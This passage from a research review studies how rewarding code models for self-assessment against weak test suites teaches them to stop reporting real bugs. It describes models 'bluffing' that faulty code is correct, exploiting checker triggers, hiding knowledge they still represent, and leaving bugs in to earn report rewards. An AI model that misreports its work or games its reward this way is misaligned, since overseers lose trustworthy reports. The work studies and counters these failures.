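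Several contest entries proposed training the reporter on labels from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would generalize beyond the best of them and report the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter might instead learn to imitate an evaluator only somewhat better than the best one in training, and inherit that evaluator's blind spots. This failure would be much less worrying for code. If a developer trained a model on results from suites of 3, 30 and 300 tests, and it learned to predict whether code would pass 3,000, its verdicts would be accurate enough for most purposes.

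One refinement is to tell the reporter which evaluator produced each label, so that it can't just learn to imitate one of them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies a version of this idea to language models, training them across a range of oversight quality to draw out their knowledge of an ideal evaluator when they are in use. The Alignment Research Center had warned that a reporter trained this way may behave badly when asked about an evaluator that never occurred in training. Asking a code model for the verdict of "a perfect suite" would carry that risk.

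Another remedy is to penalize complexity, which might favor a translator over a human simulator because a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But if the predictor is large and strange enough, the dictionary becomes more complicated than the model of human reasoning, and the penalty would then favor the simulator.

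With weak tests, a complexity penalty also has to do more than break a tie. In the early batch, the test predictor earns 0.06 more reward per program than the judge, so the penalty must cost it at least that much extra. But the penalty must not be so strong that the simplest policy wins, which is to answer "correct" every time. That policy gets 660 matches, or 0.28 less reward per program than the judge. If its complexity is roughly zero, and *J* and *T* are the complexities of the judge and the test predictor, some strength of penalty favors the judge only if

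*T* − *J* > (0.06 / 0.28)*J* ≈ 0.21*J*

So the test predictor would have to be at least a fifth more complex than the judge. If it only simulates running the code on a few typical inputs, it may well be simpler than the judge, in which case no penalty on complexity would help.

Penalizing computation time looked more promising for the vault, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues still found a counterexample, in which the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little time. For code, the penalty could easily backfire, because tracing a few ordinary inputs takes less time than searching for rare faults. It would therefore favor honest reports mainly when the model had already found the bug while writing the code.

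Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across similar situations. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions it only there is probably simulating people. A developer could similarly give a code model two tasks in which the same mistake is possible, one with a test suite that catches it and one with a suite that doesn't. A model that reported the bug only in the first task would seem to be predicting test results. The general counterexample is a reporter that learns to satisfy whatever checks people apply. But a test predictor that couldn't tell the two suites apart would pass this check without learning anything new, because it would predict the same typical suite both times.

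Contest entrants also suggested training several reporters and keeping those that agree. The Alignment Research Center replied that this can help only if some of them are already direct translators. Several self-assessments trained on the same tests, which use only odd-length inputs, would probably all agree that the median function is correct.

The remedies in the appendix on wrong labels seem to fit code best. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when the labeler is confident it is wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how the labeler might be mistaken. They also suggest finding the few labels that most strongly push the reporter toward simulation, then checking or discarding them. For code, an obvious label to recheck is a passing result for a program that the model has called broken for a specific reason. Rechecking takes extra work, but a developer can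 often do it by running the program on one more input.

### Experiments with systematically wrong labels

If training on wrong labels erased what a model knew, no later remedy could recover it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether such training erases knowledge in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using questions that didn't involve code. They trained 96 models, one for each pairing of eight base models and 12 datasets, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and incorrectly when it contained Bob. Bob's labels were wrong in a predictable way, like those of a fixed test suite. In the arithmetic task, for example, he accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

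The researchers then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, scoring them against the correct answers. The best type of probe reached an AUROC of 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53, barely above guessing. One trained on correct labels from Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The best probe recovered about three-quarters of the difference between these two scores. The models had learned to give wrong answers in Bob's prompts while still representing the right ones.

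That is encouraging, but the setup was an easier case for probes than a model trained on a weak test suite. Each model had also learned the correct answers under Alice's name, and the name marked which kind of answer to give, whereas a test suite doesn't mark its false passes. The successful probes were also trained only on correct labels. To copy the method, a developer would need a set of accurately labeled programs, perhaps short ones that someone had checked thoroughly. For security flaws, Mallen and colleagues similarly suggest training a classifier on code that people are sure about and then applying it to harder cases. The choice of layer matters too, because probes on a model's later layers sometimes matched its wrong output instead of the truth.

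Roger and colleagues ran an experiment much closer to the code problem, with less encouraging results. Some wrong functions in their dataset passed all of their tests. In one example, the task is to add two numbers and the function returns twice the first. It passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The trusted set contained only functions of at most four lines, and the researchers had removed any wrong function that passed even one test. In the rest of the training data, one in nine of the functions that passed was wrong.

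The researchers trained a model to predict the test results, then tried several ways of getting it to separate the correct passing functions from the wrong ones without true labels for the untrusted functions. None did much to close the large gap between simple baselines and a probe trained on the true labels. This is partly because the model's ability was limited, since even the probe with true labels did poorly. Results were better on a simpler dataset of Python programs that imitate the vault, where four methods beat the baselines. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close those methods came to the probe trained on true labels.

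Mallen and colleagues point out that they trained correct answers into their models and Roger and colleagues did not, which may help explain the contrasting results. A code model trained on a weak suite falls somewhere between the two, because most of its labels are correct but the incorrect ones aren't marked.

Later work has mostly studied other ways a model's answers can differ from what it knows. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a fact while denying they knew it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to expose the fact was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue. A developer could try this on code by starting the self-assessment with "This function fails when". But that opening would also encourage the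 model to invent faults in correct programs, so the developer would have to check each claimed fault by running the code.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026) looks for knowledge in a model's internal representations and reports finding it in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. To use such a method on self-assessments, a developer would also need to know how often it raises false alarms on correct programs, because these greatly outnumber false passes in most of the audited datasets.

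Training on wrong labels might also change more than a model's reports. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) claims in its full title that training language models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment. Its training data states false outcomes as fact, while a control set describes the true events. Rewarding a false verdict on a small share of programs is a much milder form of such training, so its effects could be smaller.

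## What happens to models trained on weak or missing checks?

According to the arithmetic, scoring a model's self-assessments with weak tests will teach it to stop reporting some real bugs. A direct experiment would train a model to judge its own programs, score its verdicts with a test suite that has ordinary gaps, and count how many true bug reports disappear. Two experiments each cover half of this design. *Honesty Is a Race* rewards verdicts about code, but it rewards the verdict "correct" without running any tests. Zhang used a real test suite with gaps, but rewarded only the programs, not verdicts about them.

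### A reward that takes "correct" on trust

*Honesty Is a Race* built its training set from short Python functions in MBPP. Half of the items were the original, correct functions, and half were faulty copies with one change each, such as a swapped comparison or an index moved by one. The study kept only copies that failed at least one hidden test.

The model read a function and its specification, then answered either "correct", without any justification, or "buggy", with a single call to the function as a counterexample. A checker ran that call on both the original function and the one under test. It accepted the counterexample if the function under test returned something different, crashed or ran out of time.

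One of the functions computes the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression as *a* + (*n* − 1)*d*. Its faulty copy uses *n* − 2 instead. For a progression that starts at 1 and increases by 2, the fifth term is 9, but the faulty copy returns 7, so that call is a valid counterexample.

The answer "correct" always earned a reward *b*, set at 0.3, whether or not the function worked. The answer "buggy" earned a reward *r* if the counterexample was valid and nothing otherwise. The researchers chose not to check "correct" answers with the hidden tests, which every faulty copy would have failed, so that each faulty function could stand for one whose bug the tests miss. In effect, the miss rate was 100%. They call it a bluff when a model says "correct" about a faulty function, and in this setup every bluff earned *b*.

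They briefly fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, on examples of both answers, then trained them with reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, Qwen called 66% of unseen faulty functions buggy and Phi called 65%. When the models offered a counterexample for a faulty function, it was valid 73.5% of the time for Qwen and 70.8% for Phi. This success rate before reinforcement learning is *p*.

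### Comparing the payoffs within one group

Suppose a GRPO group contains *n* answers about one faulty function, of which *k* say "correct" and the other *n* − *k* offer a counterexample. Each "correct" earns *b*, and each bug report earns *pr* on average. The expected average for the group is

(*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*) / *n*

Subtracting this average from each payoff gives the expected advantage of each kind of answer:

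advantage of "correct" = ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)(*b* − *pr*)

advantage of a bug report = (*k*/*n*)(*pr* − *b*)

The two advantages always have opposite signs, and the mix of answers in the group affects only their size. In any group that contains both answers, training favors the bug report on average if *pr* is greater than *b*, and the bluff if *pr* is less than *b*.

The differences can be tiny. With *p* = 0.735 and *r* = 0.388, a bug report from the Qwen model earns 0.285 on average, compared with 0.3 for a bluff. In a group with five bluffs and three bug reports, each bluff is about 0.006 above the average and each report about 0.009 below it. But training repeats that small push in the same direction at every step. (The researchers used a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group average. The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which moves the threshold.)

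### What the two code models learned

The researchers varied *r* and tracked how both models judged 337 unseen faulty functions and 337 correct ones. The table gives the results at the end of training, after 200 steps for Phi's run at a ratio of 1.25 and 100 steps for all other runs.

| Ratio *pr*/*b* | Qwen: faulty functions called buggy | Qwen: correct functions called correct | Phi: faulty functions called buggy | Phi: correct functions called correct |
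|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.0 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 0.95, a bug report earned only 5% less reward than a bluff, but by step 20 the Qwen model had stopped reporting bugs in its greedy answers (those generated by always picking the most likely next token). At a ratio of 2.0, both models reported at least as many bugs as before training and raised about as many false alarms.

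With the reward ratio for bug reports at 3.0, the models reported the most bugs but also called about half of the correct functions buggy. Averaged over correct and buggy functions, the Qwen model's accuracy was 73% before training, 76.5% after training at a ratio of 2.0, and 69% after training at 3.0.

The evidence for these results is limited. Each code run used a single random seed, and the models had no more than 3.8 billion parameters. The runs at 1.25 were still changing when they ended, so the threshold for code could lie anywhere between 0.95 and 2.0. The models also judged functions they had not written, and each fault was a single planted edit. A model judging its own program might find the mistakes harder to see, and it would usually also earn a reward for passing the tests.

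### Why bug reports fall before they recover

At a ratio of 1.25, bug reports earned more than bluffs, but both models reported fewer bugs at first. The share of faulty functions that the Qwen model reported as buggy fell from 66% to 26% by step 10 and to zero by step 30, and didn't start to recover until after step 60. Phi's share fell to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200.

The correct functions in the training data caused this. On those functions, a verdict of "correct" gets a reward of *b* and "buggy" gets none, so training makes the model more likely to answer "correct". The same parameters produce the verdicts on faulty functions, so the model also becomes more likely to call those correct. The researchers compared gradients and estimated that an update on a correct function changed the verdict on a faulty one about as much as an update on another faulty function did.

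In the simplest case, the two kinds of function influence the model equally, and the effect carries over fully between them. Bug reports then gain *pr* − *b* from the faulty functions and lose *b* to the correct ones, so they increase from the start only if *pr* is more than 2*b*. Using the measured values, the researchers put this starting threshold at a ratio of about 2.1.

The push from the correct functions weakens as the model learns to judge them. When the model answers "correct" all eight times for a correct function, the answers earn the same reward, so the group no longer changes the model. The effect of training then depends on how *pr* compares with *b*, and bug reports become more common again if the model still makes any.

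To test this explanation, the researchers trained the Qwen model at a ratio of 1.25 only on faulty functions. The dip disappeared, and the model called 92% of faulty functions buggy at step 10. But by step 30 it also called every correct function buggy, because nothing in training discouraged that. This was one run, but both changes were large and in the predicted direction.

The spread also works in reverse, which explains the false alarms at a ratio of 3.0. A high reward for bug reports also pushes the models toward calling correct functions "buggy". The researchers calculated that at a ratio of about 2.2, this push would outweigh the opposite push from the correct functions themselves. So for these two models, almost no ratio would increase bug reports from the start without also increasing false alarms.

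The same kind of spread appeared in a task with no code. A model solved school mathematics problems and could answer "I don't know" to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty was four times the predicted threshold, the model ended up answering "I don't know" to at least 99% of unseen problems in both runs. These included every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

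### Recovery below the threshold

Most of the other experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* used Datalog, a simple logic language. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, received some facts and rules and said whether a goal followed from them. Answering "derivable" without a valid proof earned *b*, just as an unchecked "correct" did for code. Answering "underivable" earned *r* if the model also correctly listed everything that did follow.

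In these experiments, some runs that began slightly below the threshold recovered. At a ratio of 0.95 on the easier version of the task, the share of underivable cases that the model identified fell sharply in all four runs, in one run to 6%. After 160 steps it had returned to between 68% and 85%, because training had raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87 and *pr* had overtaken *b*. At 0.93, one of two runs recovered within 100 steps, and at 0.80 none of three did.

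A control reward showed that the recoveries depended on the checker. It gave *r* for "underivable" at random, without checking the supporting list, and its average reward matched the average at the start of training. All four control runs at 0.95 collapsed to 1% or less. In those runs, justifying the answer better earned no extra reward.

When hidden tests score the verdict, a report of a bug that the tests miss is in a similar or worse position compared with those control runs. The report gets no reward however well the model has established that the bug is real, so getting better at finding such bugs can't lead the model to report them again.

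Earlier training also mattered. In one run, the researchers trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0 and then 100 at 0.95. It stayed between 89% and 99% throughout the second phase, without the deep fall that occurred in the four runs that began at 0.95.

### What a collapsed model still represents

A model that has stopped reporting underivable cases may no longer be able to recognize them, or it may still recognize them but give the other answer. To find out which, the researchers fitted a linear probe to the hidden states of the easier task's Datalog model before reinforcement learning, then applied the probe unchanged to ten collapsed models.

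The models gave the same answer to almost everything, but the probe could still separate true claims from false ones using their hidden states, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. The researchers therefore call the collapse bluffing.

But the probe's scores for underivable cases had shifted. With its original cutoff, the probe classified between 55% and 98% of them as derivable, much as the collapsed models did. The old cutoff would therefore mislead a developer, who would need some cases with known answers to set a new one. For models that had stayed honest or recovered, the original cutoff was still right at least 91% of the time.

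The same may not be true of code. Before reinforcement learning, the Datalog model identified 99% of the underivable cases, so it had a clear distinction to preserve. The Qwen code model labeled only 66% of the faulty functions as buggy. The researchers report probe results only for Datalog. If a code model doesn't reliably recognize bugs to begin with, a probe may have little to recover.

### When the tests catch some of the bugs

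Real test suites catch many bugs, a case the experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* don't cover. The payoff comparison extends to this case in one step, but no experiment described here has tested the derivation that follows.

Suppose a developer runs the tests before paying for "correct", and *m* is the miss rate. On a faulty program, "correct" now earns *mb* on average, while a bug report with a counterexample still earns *pr*. A group containing both answers then favors the report, on average, when

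*pr*/*b* > *m*

At a miss rate of 25%, roughly what the audits of real suites imply, the Qwen model's bug reports would need a reward of only 0.34*b* to score higher than not reporting. With no tests, they would need 1.36*b*.

That threshold assumes the model can't tell which bugs the tests miss. A model that learned to recognize those bugs could bluff only about them and earn the full *b* each time, so the threshold for those bugs would again be 1.

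The early dip also shrinks less than the final threshold does. Correct programs still earn the full *b* for "correct", so their push toward that answer is as strong as before. In the simplest case, with equal pushes and complete spread, bug reports increase from the start only if *pr*/*b* is more than 1 + *m*. At a miss rate *m* of 25%, this starting threshold is 1.25, down from 2 with no tests, while the final threshold falls from 1 to 0.25.

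The same reasoning applies to an ordinary self-assessment, which earns 1 if the verdict matches the test result and needs no counterexample. By the earlier arithmetic, honesty about a wrong program has an average advantage of 1 − 2*m*. But a correct program pushes toward "correct" with a strength of 1. Adding the two pushes in the simplest case gives

(1 − 2*m*) − 1 = −2*m*

The training pressures for and against reporting bugs cancel out when the tests catch every bug. If the tests miss any bugs, true bug reports at first become rarer, even if they would eventually earn more reward. They should become more common again once the model reliably recognizes its correct programs as correct, provided it still reports some bugs by then.

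This prediction depends on how much an update on one program changes the verdict on another. The researchers had fine-tuned both code models to begin each answer with the verdict, which probably makes this effect unusually strong. A model that first reasons about each program might show a much smaller dip.

### Training on tests with natural gaps

Zhang measured how a real weak suite affects the code a model writes. In the main experiment, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 400 steps on 250 MBPP tasks. One version rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and the other rewarded it for passing the much larger set of extra tests instead. Both versions used the same tasks, training settings and five random seeds.

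Before collecting the results, Zhang decided that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points on unseen tasks would count as small. The extra tests determined the scores on the 292 unseen tasks, which came from MBPP and HumanEval. The models trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than the other version, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Both versions improved on the starting model by about two to three points on the MBPP tasks and a little under two on the HumanEval tasks.

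The models trained on the extra tests were graded with tests of the same kind, which should have helped them, if anything, so the small gap is more convincing. But Zhang notes that five seeds can't reliably detect true gaps smaller than about 1.5 points, so the experiment limits how large the average loss could be but doesn't rule out a small one.

The weak test suite inflated the training reward. Models graded on the original tests received 8.37 points more during training than models graded on the extra tests, with no matching difference in skill. A developer who judged progress by training reward alone would have overestimated it.

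Some of that extra reward went to programs with real bugs. The review described earlier confirmed that 1,342 of the rewarded programs were wrong, or 47.57% of those that failed the extra tests. The interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the failures cluster in certain tasks. Most of the other failures came from faults in the extra tests, such as an invalid input, a convention the task never stated or a time limit that was too short. The estimate began at 68.84% and fell as the review identified more of these faults. The estimates for the two other small models in the study were 45.37% and 62.78%.

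### Did the models learn to exploit the gaps?

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow during training. Zhang also looked for groups in which every passing program failed the extra tests, because all the positive reward in such a group goes to suspect code. These made up 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, and their share didn't grow for any of the three models.

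The models also gave these wrong answers before training. Zhang sampled programs from the untrained models, kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and looked for 11 recurring errors. For nine of the 11, these programs gave the characteristic wrong output at least as often as the trained models' programs did. Zhang concludes that the weak tests selected mistakes the models already made, and that training did not teach the models to exploit gaps in the tests.

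The 800-step runs on the two other models, with three seeds each, mostly support this. For deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct, the experiment could probably have detected a steady rise of less than half a percentage point per 100 steps. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it would have missed a total rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time. These longer runs didn't include the main model, and none of the experiments involved large models or long software tasks.

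Zhang also checked whether the damage was greater on unseen tasks with weak original tests, but the evidence was inconsistent. For the main model, training on the extra tests gave an advantage of 1.60 points on those tasks and almost none on the others. For deepseek-coder, the difference was 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

### Why a small loss of skill says little about honesty

Zhang's models earned the same reward for a false pass as for a correct program. Within a group, the weak suite therefore failed to discourage some mistakes but didn't favor them over correct code. This helps explain why the models could receive so much undeserved reward without getting noticeably worse at programming.

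Rewarding self-assessment removes that neutrality. In the earlier group of eight passing attempts with the same median bug, Zhang's reward would give every attempt 1, so training would change nothing. If verdicts are scored too, training favors the inaccurate reports over the accurate ones, so the model learns not to report the bug, though its coding skill is unaffected.

If Zhang had scored verdicts this way, an accurate bug report on any of the 1,342 confirmed wrong programs would have counted as an error. Zhang didn't ask the trained models for verdicts, so we don't know how many accurate reports they would have made. In Zhang's separate judging study, larger models recognized their own false passes only slightly better than chance, which suggests that the smaller trained models might have made few accurate reports.

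Adding a scored verdict to both versions of Zhang's training would connect the two halves of the evidence. The experiment would mainly measure how often each version reports confirmed bugs in its own passing programs, and how often it calls correct programs wrong. The comparison would show whether natural gaps in the tests suppress true reports, or whether the model also misses most of the bugs that the tests miss.

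### Random errors and shared errors

In other experiments, training tolerated many test errors, but most of those errors were random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, researchers trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with deliberately corrupted test results. In their main experiment, they occasionally swapped passes and failures for a whole group of results, with a new random draw each time a problem came up.

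Without corruption, the model's average score on unseen problems late in training was 0.890, where 1 means passing every test. The score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, fell by 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The true losses could be somewhat larger, since the interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

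The tolerance follows from how GRPO works. Reversing all the results in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability *q*, the average advantage is 1 − 2*q* times the correct one. When 20% of groups are reversed, training still moves in the right direction on average, at 60% of its normal strength.

Other patterns of error lowered scores more at the same error rate. Reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual attempts, instead of whole groups, lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing 10% of individual test results lowered it to 0.854. These errors can change which attempts in a group look best. Each setting had only two seeds.

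The researchers also replaced the test runner with a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, which passed failing code more often. With the smaller judge, the score on real tests peaked early and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. There was only one run per judge, so the comparison doesn't establish which of the judge's errors caused the decline.

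Gupta and Joshi find a similar pattern across the 58 studies in their survey. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower the final score when training time is limited. Errors that a model can trigger are more dangerous. In a result they summarize from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the checker wrongly accepted arithmetic answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

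In their account, Zhang's false passes are among the milder errors, because the models couldn't easily turn them into extra reward. The same gaps could become dangerous when models assess their own code, because a model can say "correct" at any time, whereas exploiting a gap by writing code requires finding a particular wrong program that passes.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why errors in the same direction matter more. The researchers measured how different rewards on mathematics problems would change a model's parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The rest came from the other problems in the batch, so a single wrong label had little effect even on its own problem.

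Many wrong labels can still add up if they push the model in the same direction. The combined effect of 100 equal-sized errors is 100 times that of one error if they all push the same way, but only about 10 times if their directions are unrelated, because most of the effect cancels. A bigger batch doesn't shrink the effect of errors that share a direction relative to that of the correct labels. Wilson and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 30% of labels left the direction of the update intact, but that reversing the same share by a common rule, which picked the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it.

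When a weak test suite passes buggy code, training always rewards the model for calling that code "correct" and never for calling it "wrong". The code experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* suggest that the resulting bias can spread widely from some programs to others. Because these errors all favor the same answer, the evidence on random errors gives little assurance that self-assessments will stay accurate.

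But even when label errors all push a model in one direction, accurate labels that push the other way can outweigh them. In the earlier table, most labels on wrong programs rewarded honest reports in the early batch, but most rewarded the false verdict in the later batch.

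## Which rewards would stop punishing correct bug reports?

A developer can't solve the problem just by changing the reward for each verdict. Suppose the reward depends only on the model's verdict and the test result, and the hidden tests use only odd-length lists. The faulty median function passes, and so does a repaired version that averages the two middle values when the length is even. Because both pass, the reward for answering "wrong" must be the same for both functions, and so must the reward for answering "correct". If "wrong" gets a higher reward than "correct" on the faulty function, it also does on the repaired one, and training teaches the model to call working code broken.

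In symbols, let *R*(verdict, result) be the reward. The incentive on passing code depends on one number:

*D* = *R*("wrong", pass) − *R*("correct", pass)

If *D* is negative, the model loses reward by reporting a bug that the tests miss. If *D* is positive, it gains reward by calling any passing program wrong. If *D* is zero, its verdict on passing code doesn't affect its reward. But "wrong" still earns more when the tests fail, so a model that is even slightly unsure whether programs will pass does best by calling them all wrong. Asking the model for a probability instead doesn't solve this, because the same probability earns the most for any two programs that are sure to pass, whether or not they have bugs.

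*Honesty Is a Race* makes this point about checkers in general. A reward must be the same for any two outcomes that the checker can't tell apart. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a broader version in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on automatic checks such as tests.) If the checker accepts all correct answers, even a record of every prompt, answer, test result, probability and gradient from a training run looks the same whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. No adjustment based only on that record can therefore guarantee fewer false passes without also reducing correct answers.

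These results are worst-case because they allow any labeling of the accepted answers that is consistent with the tests. Someone who knows what a median is can rule out most of these labelings, but that knowledge comes from outside the tests.

### Changing the payoffs alone

Removing the penalty for reporting a bug in passing code still leaves accurate reports at a disadvantage, because falsely calling the code correct still earns a reward. Suppose a verdict earns 1 if it matches the test result and loses 1 if it doesn't. In the earlier group of eight attempts with the median bug, six reports called the code correct and two called it wrong. The average reward is 0.5, and each accurate report is 1.5 below it. If the developer removes the penalty, the average rises to 0.75 and each accurate report is 0.75 below it. The training pressure against honesty is half as strong but remains, because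 GRPO compares the answers in a group with each other.

A different change does help a model that can't tell which bugs the tests miss. With a miss rate of *m*, code that has an even chance of being correct passes with probability (1 + *m*)/2, so the usual reward favors the verdict "correct". The developer can restore the balance by paying more for "wrong" when the tests fail. If "correct" earns 1 on a pass, "wrong" has to earn this much on a failure:

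(1 + *m*) / (1 − *m*)

At a miss rate of 25%, that reward is about 1.67. To set it, the developer has to estimate the miss rate, which takes more information than the tests provide. If the miss rate is above one third, the reward exceeds 2, which is the total for correct code with the right verdict (1 for passing and 1 for the verdict). The model could then earn more by deliberately submitting code that fails and saying so. If the model knows that the median tests use only odd-length lists, no reward for failures will help, because the function never fails those tests.

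### The median function under six rewards

The table compares the usual reward with five alternatives. Three use information from outside the tests, and the other two stop rewarding the model's answer about correctness where the tests can't be trusted. In each cell, the first number is the reward for answering "correct" and the second is the reward for answering "wrong". For test gaps, the numbers are instead the rewards for saying nothing and for reporting that the tests omit even-length lists. The code's reward for passing the tests is added to these numbers.

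| Reward for the self-assessment | Repaired function passes odd-length tests | Faulty function fails a test on [1, 2, 3, 4] | Faulty function passes odd-length tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for matching the test result | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 1 for "correct" if the tests pass, 2 for a confirmed counterexample | 1 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| 1 for a separate report that a judge finds honest | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
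| 0.1 for reporting a real gap in the tests | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Two questions, with no reward for the answer about correctness | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| No reward on tasks with weak tests | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

The figures assume that the model can demonstrate the fault it reports and that judges and reference solutions are never wrong. Only the counterexample reward and the separate report favor answering "correct" for the repaired function and "wrong" for the faulty one that passes the tests. Both are less reliable when those assumptions don't hold.

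### Paying for a confirmed counterexample

With a reference solution, a developer can check a bug report without the hidden tests by running both programs on the model's counterexample. For the median function, the list [1, 2, 3, 4] would confirm the report even though the function passed its tests. *Honesty Is a Race* accepted a single function call as a counterexample only if the reference ran it without an error, so a model couldn't earn the reward with an empty list that also crashed the reference.

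Each check takes only two short runs, but some bugs are hard to show this way. A single call can't reproduce a fault that needs a particular database state, a series of operations or two users acting at once. Some faults of this kind appear only once in thousands of runs. If a model can explain such a fault but can't trigger it, its report earns nothing, while the false verdict "correct" still earns 1 if the tests pass. Training would then favor honesty only about bugs that are easy to demonstrate.

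Many tasks also lack a reference solution. A developer could compare the program with several independently written ones, as He and colleagues do when generating tests, or use a judge model to check whether the output violates the task description. Either method brings back some of the errors that the reference was supposed to avoid. Even with a reference, a model could learn to search for inputs that the task doesn't cover, where correct programs may differ, or for inputs so large that a correct but slower program times out. If the task states its limits, checking inputs against them would block some of these.

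The reward for a confirmed counterexample must also be large enough to make up for failed attempts to find one, but the experiments described earlier showed that too large a reward produces false alarms. *Honesty Is a Race* recommends measuring the success rate on the model in training and keeping the average reward for a bug report above the reward for an unchecked "correct" by some margin. It also recommends starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model has improved.

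The researchers tested that schedule on a harder version of their logic task, in which "underivable" corresponds to "wrong". They first trained the model for 200 steps with a reward only for answers that came with valid proof, then for 160 steps with a reward slightly too low for the original model. In three runs, the model still identified 78% to 82% of the underivable cases at the end. Three runs without the first phase ended between 20% and 47%. The researchers didn't test the schedule on code.

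In the logic task, either verdict can come with a proof, so a developer can reward only proven claims. Ordinary code is harder to prove correct. A formal proof could work, but it requires a precise mathematical specification, which most software tasks don't have.

### When leaving the bug in pays better

Rewarding counterexamples also gives a model a reason to leave in bugs it knows about when it writes the code itself. With the rewards in the table, a model that fixes the bug gets 1 point for passing the tests and 1 for the verdict "correct". If it leaves the bug in, it still gets 1 point for passing and gets 2 more for reporting the bug, for a total of 3 instead of 2.

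Smaller rewards for bug reports don't remove this conflict. Unless the model reports the bug, the developer can't tell the faulty function from the repaired one, so calling the faulty function correct earns as much as writing correct code. An honest report must therefore earn more than correct code to be worth making, which gives the model an incentive to write bugs and report them. Removing the reward for passing once a counterexample is confirmed doesn't help, because the reward for the report would then have to rise to compensate. The models in *Honesty Is a Race* had no such incentive because they judged functions they hadn't written.

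One way to avoid this is to apply the report's reward only to the words of the report, so that it doesn't directly reinforce the code. Ma and colleagues' method similarly rewards the solution and the confidence statement separately. The report's reward may still influence the code, because the same parameters produce both.

Another way is to audit a sample of programs thoroughly, whatever the model says about them. Suppose auditors check a quarter of the passing programs that the model calls correct, and the model loses 4 points for each false claim they find. Calling the faulty function correct then earns 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average. An honest report could earn a total of 1.5, more than the false claim but less than the 2 for correct code.

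Moya and colleagues tested audits on a very small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, although they rewarded answers instead of reports. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong earlier ones, so the model could pass by copying it. After ordinary GRPO training, 99.4% of the model's test answers passed but only 2.2% were correct.

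Their correction uses the audited errors to estimate which parameter change would make such errors less likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect the overall pass rate and adds the rest to the normal update. With this correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when every accepted answer was audited during training, and 95.2% when a quarter were.

Those results are promising, but the prompts encouraged one particular shortcut, so a few audits could show what to discourage. Bugs in real programs vary more, as Zhang's false passes did. Audits of real code can also be wrong, so a severe penalty for false claims would sometimes punish a model that had accurately called its code correct.

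### Rewarding a separate confession

A developer can also reward honesty in a separate report that has no effect on the reward for the task. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, describe how OpenAI trains a model to follow its answer with a "confession". In it, the model lists what its answer should have achieved, says whether it succeeded, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. They compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that a model that reports its own cheating keeps any reward it got by cheating.

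Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is the easier way to earn the confession reward, even if the judge is easy to fool. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of getting a trick past the grader, so the trick earns more on average. But once the model has used the trick, it can easily show how it worked. The judge then has to check only one admitted fault, which is much easier than searching the whole program for unknown ones. If the judge accepts half of all false denials, honesty earns more as long as the judge accepts more than half of true confessions.

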